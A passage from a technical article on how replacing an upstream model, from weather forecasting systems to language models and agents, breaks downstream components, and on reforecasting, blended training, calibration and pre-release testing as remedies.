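A more accurate model can still get wrong some cases that its predecessor got right. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, use two measures to detect this:

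Backward trust compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

Backward error compatibility = cases both models get wrong ÷ cases the new model gets wrong

Suppose an old model gets 80 of 100 cases right, a new one gets 90 right, and both get the same 75 right. The new model keeps 75 of the old model's 80 correct answers, so trust compatibility is 75/80, or 94%. It makes 10 mistakes, down from 20, but the old model made only 5 of those 10, so error compatibility is 50%.

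Some new errors appear even without an upgrade. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Average accuracy was the same, about 70.5%, but trust compatibility was only 94.5%, meaning that chance differences in training made the second model wrong on about one in 18 of the cases the first had got right.

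They then simulated a system that checks receipts for fraud. An upstream model reads the characters, and a downstream list catches fake company names such as "G00gle", spelled with zeros. The new upstream model was trained on five times as many examples, but a quarter of the labels for easily confused characters were wrong. Its overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but its accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%. For the fake name "Nlke", the estimated chance that a misreading would let it past the list rose from 55% to 86%.

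The list depended on the old reader's ability to tell a zero from the letter "o". It hadn't learned to correct the old reader's mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues estimated the failure rates from the accuracy on each character and did not run a real fraud detector.

They recommend both measures partly because a downstream component "may have learned to suppress the initial errors" of the old model. But the measures detect only new mistakes, and compensation can also fail when an old mistake disappears. In the courier example, a perfect driving-time model would make the arrival estimates too late, even though it made no new errors itself. To catch this problem, developers have to run the new upstream model with the old downstream one.

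### Language models behind unchanged prompts

Developers often replace a language model without changing its prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studies this in models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. It compares grades from successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama with human grades, using two fixed prompts. UMBRELA asks for a grade directly, while EXAM has the model work through a set of questions about the passage.

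Upgrading the model used as a judge could raise or lower its agreement with human grades, depending on the prompt. On one of two test sets, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with the UMBRELA prompt but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with the EXAM prompt. A score for either model as a judge therefore reflects both the model and the prompt.

Yu and colleagues also counted regressions, which are grades that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under UMBRELA, the regression rate was 28.0%. The paper describes this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but the accuracy figures imply that it is a share of all grades. Agreement fell by at least 20 percentage points on each test set, and losing 28% of the correct grades would lower it by at most 17 points. The newer model therefore got nearly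 half of the older model's correct grades wrong.

Regressions also occurred when the new model was better overall. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to version 3.5 raised agreement on both test sets, but 5.7% of grades went from right to wrong. For the minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the rate was 2.3%. Some of these changes may be due to chance variation between runs. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini tests three times and found that overall scores barely moved, but don't report how many individual grades changed.

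The researchers used a language model to sort the regressions in the Gemini Flash family by cause. Under EXAM, a third occurred because the new model applied a stricter threshold and gave slightly relevant passages a zero. Under UMBRELA, the most common cause (31%) was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail, and output in the wrong format caused 5%. The stricter threshold changes the scoring scale, which can disrupt any later component that uses a fixed cut-off.

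The study shows that judgments depend on the pairing of model and prompt. It doesn't demonstrate learned compensation, since no component had trained on the old model's mistakes. Someone who refines a prompt by trial and error may fit it to one model's tendencies, which would be a manual form of compensation, but the study didn't test whether that had happened.

Kim's study of open-source applications shows a more basic dependence, as many applications failed when a supplier withdrew a model because they still requested it. Others failed silently. Two coders found such failures in about 8% of the genuine moves between models that they examined. In one case, a program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Some replacement models also rejected settings that the old ones had accepted, so changing the model's name was not enough.

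Developers had to add more code to switch models when they had built more around the old one. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of six added lines, while the 62 that used a fine-tuned model needed 693. Fine-tuning alters the weights of one particular model, so developers cannot simply carry it over to a successor. Kim did not measure the quality of answers, and these figures don't show whether the tuned models had been compensating for errors elsewhere. If the models had been, developers might not have noticed, since only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test.

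### Memories written by another model

A new model may also receive text that the old one wrote. Many assistants store a memory of past work outside the model, and it remains when developers replace the model. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested whether one model could use another's notes, using two small open models, Llama and Qwen. Each model condensed 48 invented histories into notes, then answered questions using its own notes and the other model's. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training.

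| Model answering | Notes written by Llama | Notes written by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% |

Llama and Qwen both did better with Qwen's notes than with Llama's, and their scores with Qwen's notes were almost the same. The quality of the notes mattered far more than whether a model was reading its own. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 65%. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the accuracy lost with notes to the writing stage.

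The result shows that the later model depended on the earlier one but did not compensate for its errors. Neither model had trained on the other's notes, and rewriting the notes in the new reader's style did not restore performance, although that test was incomplete. When the models recorded facts in a fixed structure, changing which model wrote them made almost no difference. The researchers had designed that structure to suit the test, so other tasks may not fit a fixed structure as well.

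They also replaced the embedding model, which produces the vectors for retrieval. Vectors from the old and new versions have the same length, so a database can mix them without an error message. Converting every passage to the new version raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, and converting half of them raised it by 5.0. Half the full gain would be about 6.0 points, so most of the shortfall came from leaving half the passages unconverted. Mixing the vectors, another example of dependence on a format, seems to have lowered accuracy by only about one point.

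### Agents that inherit another model's history

An agent's full history contains examples of how the earlier model worked as well as the facts it found. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the model partway through series of related tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search, and gave the new model everything the previous one had written and done. They compared its success on the later tasks with that of the same model working from its own history.

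Weaker models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history, and stronger models did worse after inheriting a weaker one's. In the shopping tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B gained about 35 percentage points from the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. In one example, it began to write more detailed search queries, as the larger model had done, and bought the right item. When the larger model inherited the small model's history, it less often mentioned budgets or checked its work, doing so nearly as rarely as the small model.

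Past mistakes don't fully explain the effect. Choi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where both histories had the same successes and failures before the change. The shifts were smaller but in the same direction. The correlation between the gap in the two models' abilities and the change in the new model's score was 0.91. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the new model's score with its own history, so any random error in that score shifts both in the same direction.

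Summarising the old history reduced the copying, but its effect on scores depended on which model took over. Summaries raised Qwen3.5-27B's average score from 23.7 to 29.9 when it replaced Qwen3.5-4B, but lowered the smaller model's average from 28.6 to 14.7 when it replaced the larger one. The summaries may have lowered the smaller model's score by removing useful facts along with the examples of good practice.

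The stronger model copied the weaker one's shortcomings instead of offsetting them. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, and no model had learned to correct another's errors. An upgrade can therefore deliver less than expected even when the new model never adapted to the old one in training, because its input still includes the old model's work.

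## Ways to keep the system reliable through changes

When developers replace an upstream model, the most direct way to keep the system reliable is to retrain the downstream model on the new model's output. However, a new model has little past output to train on. On the day of an upgrade, a weather service may have decades of observations and years of forecasts from the old model, but only a few weeks of forecasts from the new one.

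### Rerunning the past

Weather centres can create training data for the downstream model by running the new forecasting model from the state of the atmosphere on past dates. They pair these forecasts, known as reforecasts, with the weather that followed. The downstream model then has training data that matches the new model from the start, whatever has changed upstream, including the kinds of error and the output format.

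Reforecasts take computing time and storage. ECMWF and the US weather service each produce hundreds a week (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2020, *Correcting for model changes in statistical postprocessing*). For its monthly forecasts, Canada's weather service reforecasts 20 past years, running four slightly different versions of each forecast. It then pools five neighbouring weeks, which gives 400 reforecasts for each date (Gagnon and Casati, 2016, *Post-Processing at the Meteorological Service of Canada*).

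Antolik and Baker argue in *On the Ability to Develop MOS Guidance with Short Dependent Samples* that two or three years of reforecasts would probably be enough for everyday forecasts of most weather variables. Running the model only every third or fourth day over a longer period would capture a wider range of weather with the same amount of computing. Longer records still help with rare events and with forecasts several weeks ahead.

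Developers of other pipelines can do the same if they have kept the raw inputs. For example, a company that kept its speech recordings, and not only the old transcripts, can run a new recogniser on the recordings and retrain its transcript corrector on the results, provided that the recogniser was not trained on those same recordings.

### Blending old and new data

Canada's weather service introduced model output statistics (MOS) in 1986 and had abandoned it by 1989. Wilson and Casati (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing of Operational NWP Output*, explain that model changes had become frequent and that a second weather model had doubled the work. The service went back to perfect prognosis, whose equations don't depend on one model's past forecasts. It returned to MOS in 2000 with updateable MOS, a version designed for an upstream model that changes.

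The system uses linear regression, which needs only certain totals from the training data, such as the sum of each input and the sum of its products with the observed weather. It keeps separate totals for each version of the weather model, adds to them daily and recalculates the equations about once a week. To blend two versions, it multiplies each version's totals by a weight and adds the results.

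The system ignores a new version until it has at least 30 cases for temperature and wind, or 35 for rain. Each new case then counts for up to 1.6 ordinary cases. The old cases receive whatever weight brings the total to 300, roughly the number the developers consider necessary for stable equations:

*w*ₙ*N*ₙ + *w*ₒ*N*ₒ = 300

Here *N*ₙ and *N*ₒ are the numbers of new and old cases, and *w*ₙ and *w*ₒ are their weights. The old data are no longer used once there are 300 new cases for temperature, 325 for wind and 350 for rain.

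Stauffer's *The Austrian updateable model output statistic system (A-UMOS)* gives an example of the rule with 600 old cases, a lower limit of 50 new cases and a maximum weight of 1.66. At the lower limit, the new cases contribute 50 × 1.66 = 83 to the total weight of 300. The 600 old cases share the remaining 217, or about 0.36 each. The new version supplies 8% of the cases but 28% of the weight. Its weight per case has to fall as data accumulate, because 181 new cases at 1.66 each would reach 300 on their own.

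The table shows what this achieves in the worked temperature example, where the old upstream model's estimates were two degrees too high on average and the new model has no bias but the same noise. It gives the mean squared error of the final estimate with the new upstream model, ignoring the uncertainty from fitting a rule to a limited number of cases.

| Data used to fit the downstream rule | Final error |
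|---|---|
| Old cases only | 1.5 |
| 600 old and 50 new cases, weighted equally | 1.16 |
| The same cases with the weights above | 0.81 |
| New cases only | 0.5 |

With only 50 new cases, the weighting removes about two-thirds of the harm. Some harm remains because the rule still subtracts part of the old bias and gives the upstream report less weight when there are two different biases.

The developers tested the Canadian system on a major model change in 1998. The equations often switched to different inputs after only a few new cases, then changed gradually from week to week. Forecasts of temperature, rain and wind all stayed better than those from perfect prognosis. The blending harmed wind forecasts most, possibly because the new version had a different resolution. The comparison doesn't show how much the blending itself helped, because it did not include the old, unchanged MOS equations.

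After the service switched to a new version of its weather model in September 2001, the temperature corrections still partly reflected the old version's errors. The service had run both versions in parallel for six weeks before the switch, so the training data for the first equations used with the new version included about 35 cases of its output. Over the next three weeks, the model's raw temperatures were too cold, while the corrected ones were slightly too warm. The developers expected this because most of the training data still came from the old version, which had larger errors over the course of the day.

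Stauffer reports that adding a new model version to the Austrian system takes only a few hours of work. But the system has separate equations for the warm and cold halves of the year, and collecting 300 cases for each takes about two years, so Stauffer warns that the method cannot handle a new version every year. The system also gives old cases less weight over time, which reduces the influence of rare events on training and makes forecasts of them less reliable.

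The US weather service found that even unweighted mixing of output from an old and a new model can help. In June 2006 it replaced the Eta model, which supplied its short-range MOS equations, with a new model called NMM. Antolik and Baker fitted one set of equations to a single cool season of NMM output and another to that season plus a season of Eta output. The following winter, the equations fitted to both models' output were slightly more accurate, by less than 0.2°F for temperature. Antolik and Baker expect mixing to work only when the two models are statistically similar.

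### Calculating the new correction

If developers know exactly how the upstream model has changed, they may be able to calculate the new correction without collecting any of its forecasts. Demaeyer and Vannitsem tried this with a correction that has only two coefficients:

corrected forecast = *α* + *βy*

*β* = *σₓ*/*σ*ᵧ and *α* = mean of *x* − *β* × mean of *y*

Here *y* is the upstream forecast, *x* is the true value, and *σᵧ* and *σₓ* are their standard deviations. The rule gives the corrected forecasts the same average and spread as the real weather. Like the inflated MOS wind forecasts, they are therefore not pulled towards the average, but their squared error is larger.

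The two coefficients depend only on means and standard deviations. Response theory, a method from physics, estimates how these statistics shift when a system's equations change slightly. The method follows the old model's forecasts and calculates how the change would have altered each one.

Their simple example represents both the weather and the model by a single number that random shocks disturb and that tends to return to an average:

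rate of change of *y* = −*λy* + *K* + *Q* × random noise

After a long time, *y* has a mean of *K*/*λ* and a variance of *Q*²/(2*λ*). Suppose the real weather has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while the model has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The correction then has *β* = 0.5 and *α* = −1. If an update removes a tenth of the model's error in *K* and in *Q*, the model's mean falls to 1.8 and its standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.9. The correct coefficients become *β* = 0.526 and *α* = −0.947.

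The simplest version of response theory, which assumes that effects are proportional to the change, gets the new mean exactly right and estimates the variance as 3.56 instead of 3.61. This gives *β* = 0.530 and *α* = −0.954, close to the correct values. Adding the next term makes the answer exact in this example. The simple version fails for larger changes. If the update removed half of each error, the estimated variance would be 1 instead of 2.25, and the estimated *β* would be 1 instead of 0.67.

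Demaeyer and Vannitsem then used a simplified model of the atmosphere with two layers and 20 variables. One version represented the real weather. A second, with a slightly wrong value for friction, represented the old forecasting model, and a third, with a smaller error, represented its replacement. The old correction failed completely on the new model's forecasts. For lead times of up to four days, the calculated correction almost matched one fitted to the new model's forecasts. Beyond that, a few extreme values dominated the averages. This mattered little because even a correctly fitted correction stopped helping at about the same point.

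The method has no demonstrated practical advantage yet. Twenty runs were enough to calculate good coefficients for the first two days, but so were 20 reforecasts with the new model, which are simpler to produce. The calculation also requires an explicit formula for the change and a linearised version of the old model, which predicts the effect of small disturbances. The method therefore suits adjusting a known physical equation much better than replacing one neural network with another, where every weight may differ.

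### Making the models less dependent on each other

Developers can also prepare for upgrades they know nothing about by training the downstream model on output from several upstream versions, so that it cannot fit any single version closely. Suppose half the training data in the temperature example comes from the version that is two degrees too high and half from the version with no bias. The best rule subtracts one degree and multiplies the result by a third. Its error is 0.67 with either version. A rule fitted to one version has an error of 0.5 with that version and 1.5 with the other. With a third version that reads one degree too low, the rule trained on both versions has an error of 1.0, while the rule fitted only to the old version has an error of 2.75.

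The drawback is the rise from 0.5 to 0.67 when nothing changes. The rule also makes poorer use of improvements. Stauffer suspects that this happened to the older Austrian MOS, whose training data spanned several versions of ECMWF's model. The MOS's wind forecasts seemed to gain nothing from the newest version's higher resolution. But the equations with the longest and most mixed training record worked best after the 2001 American upgrade.

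Pooling data from many places has a similar effect. The US service fits temperature equations to each station separately, but it fits rain equations to groups of stations with similar climates. When Antolik and Baker ran the old equations on the new model in 2006, the temperature errors grew by up to 25%, while the rain scores worsened by no more than about 5%. The difference may also be due to the inputs, since temperature equations rely more on conditions near the ground, which model upgrades often alter. Grouped equations give up some local accuracy in normal use.

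Calibration protects a downstream component that uses confidence scores. Developers compare the upstream model's scores with how often it is right, then adjust the scores to match. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. If labels with a score of 0.95 are right 80% of the time, a constant of 2.1 reduces the score to 0.80. The same constant applies to every case, so the most likely label stays the same and accuracy does not change.

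If developers calibrate each new version, a score of 0.8 keeps its meaning through an upgrade. They need fresh labelled examples each time, and they must set the downstream cut-off using calibrated scores from the start. Calibration cannot help if the new model makes different mistakes with the same confidence.

A similar arrangement is possible for numerical outputs. If the team responsible for the upstream temperature model measured each version's bias and removed it from the model's reports before passing them on, the downstream rule would only have to halve the reports. The rule's error would stay at 0.5 however the bias changed. The system would still compensate for the bias, but the team that knows when the model changes would make the correction.

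Positive-congruent training constrains the new upstream model instead. Its purpose is to prevent the new model from getting wrong what the old one got right. One form of it adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = error on the task + *λ* × distance from the old model's output

The distance counts for more on examples the old model got right. A larger *λ* preserves more of those answers but leaves the new model less freedom to improve.

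The temperature example shows the loss of accuracy in a simplified form, with equal weight on every case. Suppose the new model could be perfect, but training penalises its squared distance from the old report as heavily as its squared distance from the truth. The best output then lies halfway between the two, with a bias of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25.

| New upstream model | Its own error | Final error, rule frozen | Final error, rule retrained |
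|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Halfway to the old model | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.2 |

Keeping the new model close to the old one avoids most of the immediate harm but gives up accuracy that retraining could have used. The Role Anchor penalty, which ties a component to a frozen copy of itself, also reduced accuracy. Positive-congruent training, as developers normally use it, would protect compensation less well than keeping the models close, because it concentrates on the old model's correct answers. A downstream model that compensates also depends on the old model's mistakes, which this training does little to preserve.

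### Testing the pairs before release

None of these methods guarantees that a particular upgrade will be safe, so developers also need to test the new upstream model with the downstream model they already have. For three months before the 2006 replacement, the US weather service ran NMM in parallel with the Eta model and applied the existing MOS equations to both. The new model raised the average temperature error by up to 0.5°F, with the largest relative increase at the shortest lead times.

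Forecasts of dewpoint, a measure of moisture, instead became less biased with the new model, although their equations used the same inputs as the temperature equations. Antolik and Baker could not tell whether the new model predicted moisture better or the test months happened to suit it. They were right not to take the lower bias as proof that the old equations were safe to use, because an outdated correction can cancel a new error by chance.

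The service therefore kept a version of the Eta model running solely to supply the MOS equations. This preserved most of the old pairing between equations and model while the developers collected data from NMM, but it used computing time that the service wanted for other work. Forecasters also could not see the old model's output, so they could not check what the MOS forecasts were based on. By December 2008 the developers had replaced the equations, and the service no longer needed the old model.

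Keeping an old version is also useful if an upgrade goes wrong, provided that developers restore both the model and the one that corrects its errors. It also helps to upgrade the two together. In 2001, Canada launched blended equations alongside its new weather model, which avoided a period in which the new model's output went into equations fitted without it.

### Moving a commercial assistant to a new model

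Companies that rent language models often cannot keep an old version, because the supplier withdraws it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions from supplied documents. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for call-centre staff. The models Verint uses are withdrawn about once a year.

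The developers kept the same retriever and, at first, the same prompt, which they had written for Claude 3 Haiku. The software downstream of the language model required answers in a fixed XML format, including a flag for questions the model could not answer. Eleven candidate models had passed the company's checks on matters such as privacy and cost, and the next test was whether each could produce this format consistently. OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, could not. Qwen3-32B also failed at first, but adding examples of the format to its prompt solved the problem.

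The developers then compared the answers with the old model's on a small internal set of customer-service questions and on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public test. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. Three people had first graded a sample by hand to measure how often this judge was wrong. On the internal set, it accepted about 91% of correct answers but also about 38% of incorrect ones. Casey and colleagues used these rates to estimate how many answers were really correct and to calculate an uncertainty range for each comparison.

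| Candidate | Change in correct answers, internal set | Change, HotpotQA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | −9.3 points | −1.3 points | Rejected on accuracy |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 | +2.4 | Rejected on accuracy |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | +3.4 | Rejected on accuracy |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 | +7.2 | Rejected as too slow |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | +4.8 | Chosen for file processing |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 | +6.8 | Suitable, not chosen |
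| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | +6.4 | Chosen as main model |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 | +5.6 | Suitable, not chosen |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 | +8.2 | Suitable, not chosen |

The most accurate candidate, Claude 4.5 Haiku, cost more and was unavailable in some of the regions the company serves. Qwen3-32B was available in all of them at a lower price than the old model.

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between their scores. The calculation assumes that an answer is as likely to be right as wrong before the judge sees it, which brings the models' scores closer together. Without that assumption, the same error rates would make the gaps on the internal set about three times as large. That set was also small, with 51 questions according to the paper, although the percentages it reports are consistent with 94.

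Casey and colleagues also tried to adapt the prompt to Nova 2 Lite. They edited it by hand following the supplier's advice, used Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser, and used a program that searches for better prompts by scoring them on examples. None of the new prompts was clearly better than the old one. The prompt from Amazon's optimiser scored about three points lower on HotpotQA. The prompts from the search program scored 6.6 and 8.0 points higher on the internal set, but the model declined to answer more often with them and did no better on HotpotQA.

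In this case the frozen prompt worked about as well as the adapted ones, so it probably contained little that compensated for Claude 3 Haiku's particular faults. The main failure was in formatting. However, the tests compared average scores and did not count the questions that the old model answered correctly and a new one got wrong, so a customer who relied on those answers could still be worse off. The tests were also all in English, although the system supports several languages.

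### When compensation is worth keeping

Compensation makes a matched pair more accurate, so developers should not always try to remove it. Whether to keep it depends first on how long the pair stays matched. In the temperature example, a rule fitted to one upstream version has an average error of 0.5 + *f*, where *f* is the fraction of time it runs with the wrong version. A rule trained on both versions always has an error of 0.67, so the single-version rule is more accurate only when *f* is less than one-sixth. With one upgrade a year, the developers would have two months after each upgrade to retrain it.

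Waiting two years for 300 new cases in each season would far exceed that limit, so the weather services need reforecasts or blended data. A company that can rerun its archive overnight can fit its downstream model closely to an upstream model, even one that changes every few months.

Retraining also has to remain manageable year after year. After abandoning MOS, the Canadian service forecast wind with perfect-prognosis equations and a small adjustment fitted to recent model output. This method beat the older MOS forecasts of wind speed by about 1.5 knots. The adjustment needed refitting after every model change, but it stayed in use from 1989 to 2000 while the weather model changed several times. Wilson and Casati write that its quality must have declined, although forecasters never complained.

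According to Gagnon and Casati, the service still faced a choice in 2016 between updateable MOS, which gave more reliable forecasts but needed constant monitoring, and perfect prognosis, which was less reliable but needed almost no maintenance. Some of the perfect prognosis equations dated from 1987. In 2018 the service replaced its updateable forecasts of rain and cloud with smoothed output from the weather model, mainly to reduce maintenance. Five years earlier, the updateable cloud forecasts had been right about 15% more often than the weather model's own, so the change probably reduced accuracy somewhat.

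Finally, compensation is safer when developers know which error it cancels. The courier company could keep its ten-minute correction as a separate, labelled step instead of leaving it hidden in the arrival model's weights. Whoever repaired the driving-time model could then remove the correction the same day without retraining anything.
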